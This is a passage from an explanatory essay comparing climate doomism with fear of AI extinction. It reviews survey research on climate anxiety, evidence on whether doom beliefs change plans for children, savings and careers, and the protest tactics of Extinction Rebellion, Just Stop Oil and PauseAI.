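Bendell has moved in the opposite direction. *What We Grieve* (Bendell, 2026) lists, among the things he and others mourn, their lost faith in "sacrificial action and mass mobilisation" as a way to bring about lasting change. He watched climate campaigners spend decades attempting what MIRI has attempted for about three years. Their experience is a reason to doubt that attention will lead to binding rules, though a ban on superintelligence would require much less of ordinary people than giving up fossil fuels.

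### Is there anything to adapt to?

Both men worry about what frightened people will do. Bendell introduced reconciliation partly because readers were demanding draconian measures, and Yudkowsky wrote much of his post to discourage wild schemes. Both also want people to act without relying on success. Bendell thinks a loving act is worth doing even if it changes nothing, but by Yudkowsky's measure a grief circle would earn dignity only if it helped someone do work that made survival more likely. In its ordinary sense, "dying with dignity" describes Bendell's position better than Yudkowsky's, and Bendell himself chose the comparison with a terminal patient.

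The two movements fear different things, which explains much of this. People would survive a collapse, and some would cope better because they had stored water, learned to grow food or got to know their neighbours. Extinction would leave nobody to benefit from such preparations. Of Bendell's original four questions, resilience and restoration make sense only if there are survivors. Relinquishment could mean giving up the attempt to build superintelligence, but that would be prevention rather than adaptation. Only reconciliation applies unchanged to AI doom, since people can make peace with one another and with death even if nobody will outlive them.

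People can adopt either practice without sharing the pessimism that inspired it. Someone who puts the chance of collapse at 10 per cent has good reason to want capable neighbours, who would also be useful in an ordinary flood. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 20 per cent has good reason to try to lower it. Bendell's questions would also be useful to people who survived an AI disaster, such as a cyberattack that cut off power and food for months, or a gradual loss of control in which they still had to decide what to keep.

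## What does believing in doom do to mental health?

Researchers have surveyed tens of thousands of people about their distress over climate change but have hardly studied fear of an AI catastrophe. The climate surveys show that distress is common among young people. It is much less clear that belief in doom causes this distress, and some evidence suggests that people who already feel bad are more likely to adopt the belief.

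### How many young people think humanity is doomed?

The best-known survey, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries. Of these, 55.7 per cent said climate change made them think "humanity is doomed". The share ranged from 42 per cent in Nigeria to 74 per cent in India. More than 45 per cent of all respondents said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

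The wording probably raised these numbers. Hickman and colleagues let people answer only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", so a passing gloomy thought counted as much as a firm conviction. People could answer "yes" on daily life if they had trouble with just one of a list of activities, including eating, sleeping, work and having fun. The researchers did not measure mental health, and they warn that their combined figures do not represent the world. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey but had no part in the analysis. Respondents did not know the topic when they agreed to take part, so it is less likely that worried people volunteered in unusual numbers.

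*Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey from 2023, again done with money from Avaaz, of 15,793 Americans of the same ages. This time people could choose from a range of answers, and the researchers counted "moderately" or stronger as agreement. They found that 62.9 per cent thought humanity was doomed and 38.3 per cent said their feelings harmed their daily lives. The American figures in 2021 were 46 and 26 per cent, but the new answer options may account for some or all of the rise.

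Many of these young people were not climate doomists in the strict sense. In the 2023 survey, 62.9 per cent called humanity doomed, and 72.8 per cent said they were likely to vote for candidates who support aggressive climate policies. These figures add up to 135.7, so at least 35.7 per cent of the sample must have given both answers. That is more than half of those who called humanity doomed, and they would have little reason to vote for climate action if they thought nothing could help.

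### How do researchers measure climate anxiety?

People use "climate anxiety" for anything from ordinary worry to symptoms that keep someone from working. The Climate Change Anxiety Scale, by the psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia, covers the more severe end. According to *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale*, it has eight items on thoughts and emotions, such as nightmares, crying and trouble concentrating, and five on daily functioning, such as work and friendships. People rate each item from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always), so totals run from 13 to 65.

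*Mental health after compounding natural hazard exposure in New South Wales* treats a total of 21 or more as a sign of mild to moderate distress. Someone can reach 21 by answering "rarely" to eight items and "never" to the other five (8 × 2 + 5 × 1), so reaching the cut-off falls far short of a diagnosis.

In *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026) put six of the items to 2,087 British adults. They classed 37 per cent as having no climate anxiety, 49 per cent as having mild anxiety and 14 per cent as having high anxiety. "High" meant only that a person's average answer was above "rarely", so the share whose lives climate anxiety often disrupts is probably smaller than 14 per cent. Younger people were more anxious, which may explain part of the gap between this result and the 45 per cent in the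 ten-country survey. That survey's yes-or-no question probably explains much of the rest.

### When does anxiety lead to action?

In the British survey, people with high anxiety rated themselves 1.2 points more likely, on a five-point scale, to take part in activism than people with no anxiety who were equally concerned about the climate. But the researchers asked only what people expected to do in the next year. They also asked about anxiety and activism at the same time, so activism may have made some people anxious rather than the reverse.

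Other results are mixed. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite two American studies that found no link between climate anxiety and behaviour, and an Australian survey in which people who felt anxious or afraid took less part in collective action. In a study of 32 countries, anxious people behaved in more environmentally friendly ways in 25 but protested more in only 12. The same study found that they had lower well-being in 31 countries, according to *Eco-anxiety’s dual role in adherence to the Mediterranean and DASH diets*.

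Acting with other people may soften the effect. One study cited by Wolstenholme and colleagues found a weaker link between climate anxiety and depression among people who took part in collective action, but not among those who acted individually. Companionship and shared purpose could explain this, or people who are less depressed may find it easier to take part.

### Does the belief cause the distress?

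People with more climate anxiety tend to have more symptoms of depression and general anxiety. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the relationship of eco‐emotions* combined studies of young adults and found that climate anxiety had a correlation of 0.29 with depression and 0.34 with general anxiety, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some of this may come from the questionnaires, because trouble sleeping or concentrating can raise a person's score for both climate anxiety and depression.

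The rest has three main explanations. Belief in catastrophe may make people distressed, distressed people may find catastrophe easier to believe in, or heavy exposure to alarming news may cause both. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by surveying people once, but by following the same people for years they can at least see whether the belief or the distress comes first.

*Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* (Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio, 2026) is the largest such study and the closest to climate doomism. It used data on 34,318 people in Britain, collected in two rounds about six years apart. One question was whether climate change was beyond control and it was "too late to do anything". People who felt worthless in the first round were more likely to agree in the second. This was the strongest link the researchers found between distress and belief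 in either direction, but it was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.066). People who thought in the first round that it was too late felt slightly less under strain in the second (−0.016).

People who believed their own actions contributed to climate change, by contrast, later slept slightly worse. The links between climate beliefs and later distress were clearest among people who thought politicians listened to the public. Perhaps giving up relieves people of a duty to act. But some of those who say it is too late may not care much, or may be repeating a common argument against climate policy, so the finding doesn't show that doomism is good for anyone.

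Two other studies also cast doubt on the idea that worry about the climate makes people ill:

- Vergunst, Prentice and colleagues (2023), in *Association of youth climate worry with current and past mental health symptoms*, followed 1,325 Canadians. Those who were anxious as teenagers worried more about the climate at 23, and earlier mental health largely explained the link between their worry and their symptoms.
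- Major-Smith, Halstead and Major-Smith (2025), in *Does concern regarding climate change impact subsequent mental health?*, studied 5,146 people in Britain. Once the researchers had allowed for earlier mental health, concern about the climate at 30 did not predict depression, anxiety or well-being one or two years later. They could have missed a small effect, and they measured concern, which is milder than anxiety.

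Some evidence points the other way. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* (Gordon, Bower and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 young adults for a year after the severe bushfires of 2019–20. It linked climate distress to rising depression and stress, though not to anxiety or poor sleep. But its measure of climate distress asked people whether climate change made them feel "depressed", "hopeless" and "stressed", so it overlapped with the outcomes it was meant to predict. Major-Smith and colleagues also describe a study of 11 European countries in which climate worry was weakly linked to anxiety and had little link to depression or sleep.

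On this evidence, distress leads to belief in doom at least as much as the reverse, and both effects look small. None of these studies tested the third explanation. In the 2023 American survey, 75 per cent said news about climate or weather contributed to their feelings, but people may misjudge what affects them. Gordon and colleagues list media exposure among the unmeasured factors that could have distorted their results.

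Helminen and colleagues say they would have needed at least three rounds of data to separate changes in a person from stable traits such as neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions. Experiments would be more convincing than extra rounds of data. Researchers could treat a randomly chosen half of a group of depressed people first and see whether belief in doom weakened in that half. They could also give some believers good evidence that catastrophe is less likely than they think and see whether those people felt better. If neither made that difference, but a month without alarming news reduced both belief and distress, the news would be the most likely cause.

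### What is known about fear of AI?

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The pollsters asked about belief, though, and someone can believe this without being distressed by it.

A Thriveworks poll reported in KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) found that only about one in four Americans felt anxious about AI at all. Thriveworks sells therapy, and its poll covered every kind of worry about AI. If both polls are roughly right, at least half of the people who think AI will probably destroy humanity are not anxious about it. The comparison is crude because the polls used different samples and questions, but it suggests that many people hold this belief without much anxiety.

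Worrying about losing work to AI is different from fearing extinction. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a report that 41 per cent of American workers worry that AI will make their jobs obsolete. Some clinicians have proposed calling the anxiety, low mood and sense of worthlessness that can accompany this fear "AI replacement dysfunction". It is not an official diagnosis, and a person could have all these symptoms while thinking extinction absurd. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, reports that more people are taking fears about AI to therapists, but those fears include much more than catastrophe.

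No one seems to have published a long-term study of people who fear extinction from AI, or a survey of their mental health comparable to the climate ones. The evidence is mostly anecdotal and comes largely from people who work on the problem.

### Accounts from AI safety workers

A psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety describes recurring problems in *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to ai safety*, using cases altered to protect the clients. Some clients come to think that AI will bring either doom or utopia, and that everything else, even exercising or flossing, is therefore pointless. A therapist sees only people who seek help, so these cases can't show how common such problems are. In the comments, a newcomer wrote that the field felt much less supportive than other technical fields they had worked in, which suggests that some of the strain comes from working conditions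 rather than from believing in doom.

Loneliness is another complaint. The post *knowing too much alone* says that people who work on AI risk may keep quiet about how the work affects them because they expect ridicule. It compares their distress with climate anxiety, which some researchers have likened to "pre-traumatic stress", a reaction to a disaster that has not yet happened. Climate activists, however, can point to floods and fires that everyone has seen.

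Members of these communities disagree about how much special help they need. One commenter on *mental health challenges in the ai safety ecosystem* disagreed with a more sceptical reader, arguing that constant work on catastrophic risks can cause burnout and a kind of second-hand trauma, so support should fit the field. The clinician Ramaiz (2026) says in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* that AI researchers often spend their first few sessions explaining their jobs. Ramaiz founded the Frontier Therapist Network, which plans to offer licensed therapists free online classes in January 2027 and publish a directory of those who complete them.

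Climate activists have had longer to organise support, such as the Deep Adaptation Forum's grief circles, but ordinary services have been slow to adapt. A counsellor in *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of services for young people with climate distress, called the subject "an unknown land". There is no sign that researchers have tested whether the grief circles or the new AI network makes people feel better.

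### Is it an illness or a reasonable response?

Many researchers object to treating climate distress as a disorder. Hickman and colleagues call the distress rational, and think that advising individuals to cope better does too little to hold governments responsible. In their survey, people who felt betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts than others who were equally worried. *Scoping review*, which covers research on young people, points out that patients with depression or generalised anxiety usually have an unrealistically dark view of the future, whereas fear of climate change can be realistic.

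Treatment can be warranted even if the fear is justified. A bereaved person has suffered a real loss and may still need help if they cannot eat or work months later. Gordon and colleagues call climate distress a rational response but also ask for treatments that reduce the harm it does. The finding about worthlessness is another reason to look for ordinary depression in someone who says it is too late, since a doctor can treat depression without judging whether the person is right about the climate.

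In rare cases, fears about the climate have been part of the background to a suicide. Two American environmentalists took their own lives, one in 2018 and one in 2022, apparently in protest over climate change. In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported the suicide of a man who had become isolated and intensely anxious about the climate and had spent weeks discussing his fears with a chatbot. Suicide usually has several causes, so these cases cannot show how much a belief in doom contributed. Vergunst and colleagues found more suicidal thoughts among young adults who worried about the climate, but concluded that earlier mental health largely explained such links. Anyone with suicidal thoughts needs immediate help from a crisis line or a doctor, however realistic their fears are.

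For less urgent cases, the right treatment depends partly on what the person believes. KIRO 7 reports that therapists' advice for anxiety about AI includes challenging negative thoughts. This suits someone who is certain that everyone will be dead by a particular date, because the evidence does not support that certainty. It works less well for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, since some leading researchers give similar figures and a therapist is in no position to correct the estimate. The therapist can still question the conclusions the client draws from it, such as that rest is irresponsible or that saving the world depends on them alone.

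## Do believers change their plans for children, savings and careers?

Some people have decided not to have children, save for a pension or pursue a degree because they fear the future, and many more say that fear affects their plans. Researchers find a much smaller effect when they study how large groups behave. They have mainly studied whether fear of climate change affects decisions to have children, so the evidence on savings, careers and AI consists largely of individual cases.

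### BirthStrike

The singer Blythe Pepino founded BirthStrike for Climate in Britain after reading the IPCC's 2018 report and attending an Extinction Rebellion seminar. Members said publicly that they were "too afraid to have kids" because they expected the environmental crisis to bring down civilisation. About 140 people made such declarations in the first two weeks. McMullen's *‘Too afraid to have kids’* explains that Pepino wanted to alarm comfortable people into demanding action from governments and companies. She thought action could still help, so she was not a doomist in the strict sense.

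Many people mistook the campaign for an instruction to have fewer babies to cut emissions, although BirthStrike rejected that argument. Journalists often paired its members with campaigners against overpopulation. On Fox News in March 2019, Tucker Carlson suggested to Pepino that she wanted humanity to commit collective suicide. The campaign eventually left her burned out. Its leaders also came to think it was dangerous, because governments have used fear of overpopulation to justify forced sterilisation. They closed it in the summer of 2021, said its name had been a mistake, and proposed a private support group instead.

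McMullen and Dow argue in *Ringing the existential alarm* that the campaign provoked so many anxieties that people could not hear its warning. The tactic was also weak because no minister or oil company loses anything when a stranger stays childless, whereas an ordinary strike costs an employer money. McMullen and Dow describe the members as people who were reconsidering having children, so it is unclear how many changed their plans.

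### Do people who fear climate change have fewer children?

Pew Research Center (2024) asked Americans under 50 who did not expect to have children about their reasons. Concern about the environment, including climate change, was a major reason for 26 per cent, compared with 6 per cent of childless people aged 50 and over. But respondents could give several major reasons, and 57 per cent of the younger group said they just didn't want children. In Pew's 2021 survey, 56 per cent of a similar group said the same, and only 5 per cent of those with some other reason mentioned the environment, or about 2 per cent of the whole group. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show a trend, but the gap between 26 and 2 per cent suggests climate change is usually one reason among several.

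In a 14-country survey reported by the United Nations population agency (UNFPA, 2025), nearly one in five people said that fears about the future had led or would lead them to have fewer children than they wanted. Those fears included wars and pandemics as well as climate change. Twice as many people, 39 per cent, cited money.

Studies disagree on whether environmental concern affects people's intentions to have children. Population Europe describes work by the demographer Elena Bastianelli on people aged 18 to 40 in Finland, Estonia and Sweden. Those with strong concerns about climate change were less likely to intend to have children, mainly because more of the childless among them wanted none. Jylhä, Kolk and Fairbrother (2025), in *Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment*, looked only at Sweden and found no clear link between environmental concern and either intentions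 or the number of children people had. Yet according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Swedes worry about the environmental consequences of childbearing*, a clear majority of Swedes thought environmental considerations should influence the decision, so many of them evidently support a principle they do not follow themselves.

The best evidence comes from studies that follow childless people and record who later has a child. *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) followed 1,972 people in the United Kingdom for six years, during which about 24 per cent became parents. People with greener habits, such as taking fewer flights and buying recycled paper, were less likely to have a child. Someone with extremely green habits had an estimated 19 per cent chance of having a first child, compared with 29 per cent for someone at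 the opposite extreme.

But people's opinions about climate change, including the belief that it was beyond control, did not clearly predict births. If fear of catastrophe were the cause, opinions should have predicted births at least as well as shopping habits did. Powdthavee and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people who care more about independence than possessions may both live greener lives and want fewer children.

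Peters, Striessnig and colleagues (2025), in *Too worried about the environment to have children?*, used German data going back to 1984 and found that people who had major environmental concerns between the ages of 16 and 23 were about as likely as others to be parents by 40. In a larger sample of 6,730 people, those with major concerns had a 7 per cent lower rate of first births, which could easily be chance. The difference was clear only among people born before 1970, who had grown up with acid rain and the Chernobyl disaster. In that group, those with major concerns had a 23 per cent lower rate than the rest. There was no such gap among people born later, who have heard far more about climate change.

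The question in the German survey was about the environment in general, which may have hidden an effect. Golovina and Jokela, using the same survey, found that childless people who were highly worried about climate change specifically were 16 per cent less likely to become parents. Those highly worried about the economy were 25 per cent less likely. Overall, climate worry probably has a small effect on births, if any. None of these studies looked separately at people who are sure civilisation is ending, so the effect on them could be much larger.

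### Do parents fear AI in the same way?

There seem to be no comparable surveys or birth studies on fear of AI. In *Parents confront a new fear*, Shammas (2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who stopped in the street when she read warnings of extinction on her way home from her children's school. She was clearly afraid, but she already had children. The Washington Examiner's *AI anxiety is undermining families* (2026) connects AI with falling birth rates, but attributes the link to economic insecurity rather than fear of extinction.

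The rest of the evidence is forum discussion. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told readers to go ahead and have children. One reader replied that they would not, because they didn't want their children to die early. Another was considering having children without saving up first, since the money might never be needed. The same fear affected these two readers in opposite ways, so its overall effect is hard to guess.

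### Who has stopped saving for retirement?

In August 2025 Soares told The Atlantic that he does not put money into a retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made a similar but weaker remark in the same article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*. He expected everything to be "fully automated" by the time he could draw on retirement savings, and added, "if we're around". Futurism's *AI Death Cult* reported that he expected humanity to be gone by then, but Hendrycks had mentioned two possibilities, and in one of them people are alive but may not need a pension.

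Nuclear strategists had the same idea in the 1950s. Mowshowitz repeats a story that employees of RAND, an American research institute that worked on nuclear war, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND employee who lived to be 92, later recalled declining to join the pension plan for this reason.

### When does saving stop making sense?

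If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent per decade, the chance of surviving three decades is 73 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so someone who plans to retire in 30 years will probably need retirement savings. If the chance of extinction is 90 per cent per decade, the chance of surviving that long is only 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

A yearly risk of extinction acts like a cut in the interest rate. If r is the interest rate after inflation and h is the chance of extinction each year, the expected return on savings is:

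(1 + r)(1 − h) − 1, or roughly r − h

A risk of 10 per cent per decade is about 1 per cent per year, so savings that earn 4 per cent still have a worthwhile expected return of about 2.9 per cent.

How much to save depends on more than the average return, because extra money matters more the less a person has. Suppose a person splits a sum between spending now and spending in 30 years, and each doubling of spending is worth the same to them at either time. If their chance of surviving the 30 years is s, the best share to save is s / (1 + s), whatever the interest rate.

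| Risk of extinction per decade | Chance of reaching year 30 | Expected return on savings that earn 4% | Best share to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 73% | 2.9% | 42% |
| 30% | 34% | 0.4% | 26% |
| 50% | 12.5% | −3.0% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% | −17.4% | 0.1% |

A risk of 10 per cent per decade therefore reduces saving only modestly. Even at 50 per cent a decade, when savings lose value on average, it makes sense to save something for the one-in-eight chance of reaching old age. Someone who sees a 76 per cent total chance of doom before retirement should still save about 19 per cent of the sum. Saving nothing makes sense only for someone who thinks survival is very unlikely or that survivors won't need savings.

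The second belief is uncertain too. Full automation might make everyone rich, but Mowshowitz thinks starting with capital would be very important in some futures. He also points out that an American can empty a retirement account early for a penalty of 10 per cent plus the tax due, so people who save now can still change their minds.

The same arithmetic applies to children. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent per decade, there is about an 83 per cent chance that it will not happen before a child born today turns 18. If the risk is 90 per cent, the chance is less than 2 per cent. This arithmetic does not apply to climate collapse, which would leave survivors, though their pension funds might be worthless. Someone who expects collapse therefore has a reason to move savings into land, tools and skills, but not to spend everything now. Bendell's farm school in Indonesia is consistent with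 his predictions.

### Would interest rates show that investors expect doom?

*AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that if enough people expected extinction, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise. The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know. Lenders who would accept 3 per cent after inflation if there were no risk of extinction would want about 4.1 per cent if the risk were 10 per cent per decade, and about 30 per cent if it were 90 per cent. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to make everyone much richer, because they would have less reason to save now. Long-term real rates were below 2 per cent when the paper was published, so it concluded that investors as a group expected neither outcome within 30 years.

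One reply is that investors could be wrong, and that nobody can make much money by correcting them. Normally a trader who spots a mistaken price profits when it changes. Someone who borrows heavily because they expect the world to end in 2033 gains only by spending the money before then, or if other investors become frightened in time. Mowshowitz advises against taking on debt other than a mortgage, because the borrower has to repay it if the world is still here in 2033.

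The argument also doesn't work for small or distant risks. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century would add only about a tenth of a percentage point to interest rates. Fear of AI might even lower rates, if people saved more in case they lost their jobs or in case capital became decisive.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term American bond yields tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In their model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or limitless abundance, as less likely. A rise would not have proved the opposite, because companies borrowing to build data centres also push rates up. Interest rates are fairly good evidence that most investors did not expect doom soon, but much weaker evidence that doom is unlikely, since few investors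 have studied the question and those who have can't profit much from being right.

### Leaving a job or a degree

Some people have changed careers over AI. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon wrote when he resigned that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them.

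Forbes reported in August 2025 that Alice Blair had left MIT because she was afraid AI would kill her before she could graduate. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety. Adam Kaufman left Harvard for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Nobody seems to have counted how many students have done the same.

People have been leaving jobs over climate change for longer than over AI. McPherson gave up his university post in 2009 and moved to a homestead in New Mexico. The climate scientist James Hansen retired from NASA in 2013 to spend more time on campaigning and lawsuits. In 2022 Caroline Dennett, a safety consultant, publicly quit working for Shell after 11 years because it was still expanding oil and gas production. Hansen was 72 when he left NASA, and Hinton was 75 when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, so both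 had less to lose than a student or a mid-career consultant.

People who fear AI can also join the industry in the hope of making it safer, an option climate campaigners rarely choose. Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working to make it more powerful, so a sincere career change can still make the problem worse.

### The case for a normal life

Mowshowitz thinks doom is very likely, but he still advises people to save, raise families and keep their options open, mainly because they may be wrong about the danger or its date. He argues that even the most extreme forecasts leave enough time for people who run up debts and neglect their health to face the consequences, which arrive within a few years. He also thinks that living only for pleasure stops being enjoyable after a few months, and that people who exhaust themselves are less use to any cause. Those who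 stay healthy and solvent can act if a real opportunity comes up.

Mowshowitz gives the example of Cate Hall, who once burned her bridges because of beliefs about the future that she later admitted made little sense. Another person says dozens of others did something similar at the time. Mowshowitz thinks they had largely copied the belief from one another, and he asks readers to consider whether they are doing the same.

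The advice on money is convincing, since the table supports it for most levels of risk. His claim about forecasts is weaker than it was in 2023, because some people now expect decisive events within two or three years, which may be too soon for anyone to face the consequences of their debts. His advice on children relies on a value judgement. He would rather exist for a short time than not at all, and thinks children are worth having even if the world then ends. A parent who would find it unbearable to lose a child early could accept all his facts and still decide differently.

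Most people can take the danger seriously without abandoning all their plans. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose AI timelines had shortened by about 20 years in a few months, still saved for retirement but spent more freely, held more parties and moved into AI work. Mowshowitz recommends similar small shifts, such as slightly bringing forward the things one most wants to do.

### Do sacrifices show that people mean it?

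The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have challenged AI pessimists to back their beliefs with money. The psychologist Paul Bloom describes a computer scientist who put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 99 per cent, but avoided saying whether he saved for retirement. The question is fair for someone that certain. By the formula above he should save about 1 per cent, so an ordinary pension would suggest that he doesn't fully believe his own number. But someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent per decade should save almost as much as their neighbours, so their pension is no sign of hypocrisy.

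SmarterArticles makes a similar complaint about the public. More than half of the Americans in the YouGov poll thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 85 per cent of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. These answers don't conflict either, because one person who stops using a chatbot hardly changes the risk. Habit may also explain much of this behaviour, since even people with a terminal illness seem to change their everyday spending surprisingly little.

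How much people give up for a belief is a better guide to their sincerity than how dramatic the gesture looks. Soares can spend the money he doesn't save, so he loses something only if he is wrong. Kokotajlo expected to lose a fortune immediately, which is much stronger evidence that he meant what he said. Neither decision is evidence that the belief is true. McPherson, for example, gave up a professorship, and the date by which he predicted human extinction has passed.

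A sacrifice may also make a belief harder to give up. Mowshowitz warns that people find it difficult to admit a mistake when the consequences seem too dire. Hall admitted hers anyway, and BirthStrike's leaders publicly abandoned a campaign built on their own private lives, though they still held the fear behind it. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to compare people who made large sacrifices with equally convinced people who made none, and see which group changed its mind more readily after a failed prediction. The effect is probably strongest for choices that people can't undo. A student can go back to university and a saver can start again late, but a woman who stayed childless into her fifties because she expected catastrophe usually can't reverse that choice, so she has more reason to keep believing she was right.

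## What did AI protest groups take from climate direct action?

AI protesters have blocked doors, gone on hunger strike and tried to make their trials about the danger they were protesting, as climate activists did before them. They have not achieved mass arrests because too few people take part. The two best-known groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, disagree about whether to break the law.

### Extinction Rebellion's plan

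Hallam and the other founders of Extinction Rebellion believed that decades of marches and petitions had failed, and that governments would act only if large numbers of people broke the law peacefully. They launched the group in London in October 2018 with three demands: that the government tell the truth by declaring a climate emergency, cut net emissions to zero by 2025, and let a citizens' assembly decide how. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and then make recommendations. Extinction Rebellion wanted one because it thought politicians who had to win elections would never propose drastic enough measures.

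Extinction Rebellion planned for its members to be arrested. If hundreds of people sit in a road and accept arrest, the police run short of officers and cells. The government can then tolerate the disruption or jail people such as retired doctors and vicars, which may win the protesters more sympathy. In April 2019 members occupied Waterloo Bridge, Oxford Circus and other London sites for eleven days, and police arrested more than 1,100 of them.

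Parliament declared a climate emergency on 1 May, and in June the government set a legal target of net zero by 2050, 25 years later than the protesters wanted. Ministers had asked their official advisers about a net-zero date shortly before Extinction Rebellion launched, so the group was not solely responsible for the target. Parliamentary committees also convened a citizens' assembly of 108 people, but its recommendations were not binding. At the start of 2023 Extinction Rebellion announced that it would stop using public disruption as its main tactic and try to attract bigger crowds instead.

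### The 3.5 per cent rule

Extinction Rebellion's principles set a goal of mobilising 3.5 per cent of the population, or about 2.4 million people in Britain. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan had studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at its peak.

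These campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. A dictator can fall in a week if soldiers stop obeying orders, but cutting emissions takes decades of building and spending, and an elected government can often wait for protesters to go home.

In 2020, Chenoweth published cautions about the 3.5% threshold. Two campaigns, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, had failed despite passing it, and most successful campaigns had never reached it. Chenoweth called it a rule of thumb about the past and warned that it might not apply to campaigns for policy change. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people are more willing to join a movement that already seems to be winning.

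### Just Stop Oil and the prison sentences

Just Stop Oil, which Hallam also helped to found, began in 2022 with a single demand, that the British government stop licensing new oil and gas projects. It needed far fewer people than Extinction Rebellion because a handful could close a motorway. In November 2022 police arrested 45 protesters who had climbed or tried to climb gantries over the M25, the motorway around London.

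Judges responded with long prison sentences. Sixteen protesters appealed, and the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025) gives the results:

| Protest | Original sentences | After appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the M25 protest (5 people) | 4 to 5 years | 2½ to 4 years |
| Climbing the M25 gantries (5 people) | 20 to 24 months | one cut from 20 to 18 months |
| Occupying tunnels near an oil terminal (4 people) | 15 to 36 months | unchanged |
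| Throwing soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* (2 people) | 20 and 24 months | unchanged |

On appeal, the judges cut Hallam's sentence from five years to four. They accepted that a protester's conscience is relevant to the sentence, but said someone who acts on it can still be highly culpable. According to The Climate Litigation Database's *R v Hallam and others (Appellants)*, they also objected that the protesters had set out to coerce people rather than persuade them. That is a fair description of the strategy. In October 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

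Juries have been less predictable. In one M25 case the judge ruled out every legal defence, and the jury found all six defendants guilty (Just Stop Oil, 2025). But another jury cleared three people over a protest at Stonehenge, according to DW. In February 2026 a third jury unanimously acquitted six health workers who had cracked windows at the bank JP Morgan, even though they too had no legal defence left (Garden Court Chambers, *Extinction Rebellion medics unanimously acquitted despite defences being withdrawn*).

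Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its direct action, and held its last protest on 26 April. By its own count, police had arrested 3,300 people and more than 180 had spent time in prison. In a statement reprinted in The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025), it declared victory because ending new oil and gas was "now government policy". The Labour government had promised to issue no new licences, but that doesn't show that the protests persuaded it. Just Stop Oil also cited court rulings against new fossil-fuel projects. Blooloop lists an oil scheme in Surrey and a coal mine in Cumbria among the projects that judges stopped. Local campaigners and Friends of the Earth had brought those cases.

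In the same statement, Just Stop Oil called the death or displacement of billions of people, and the collapse of the global economy, "unavoidable". The group therefore ended by claiming success on its one practical demand while making a doomist forecast about everything else. It concluded that only a revolution would help.

### PauseAI stays within the law

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 to seek an international pause on the most advanced AI. The group took the idea of a mass movement from climate campaigners but rejected their lawbreaking. It makes protesters promise to be nonviolent and respectful, including to the police, and warns that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". It told supporters that a 2026 protest in Brussels was lawful and that the police had authorised it. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for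 an AI pause*, PauseAI rejects the label "doomer" because it thinks a pause is achievable.

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that AI safety already has good arguments and detailed policy proposals but lacks enough organised citizens to make politicians act on them. Extinction Rebellion's reasoning is similar. On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI.

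*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and imagines a march of a million people that forces the prime minister to open negotiations. Its author pictures public concern as a bell curve. Few people are worried enough to protest at first, but as AI improves, the threshold moves towards the crowded middle of the curve and the numbers rise quickly. If the trend continued from 300 people in February 2026, attendance after m months would be:

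300 × 2^(m/7)

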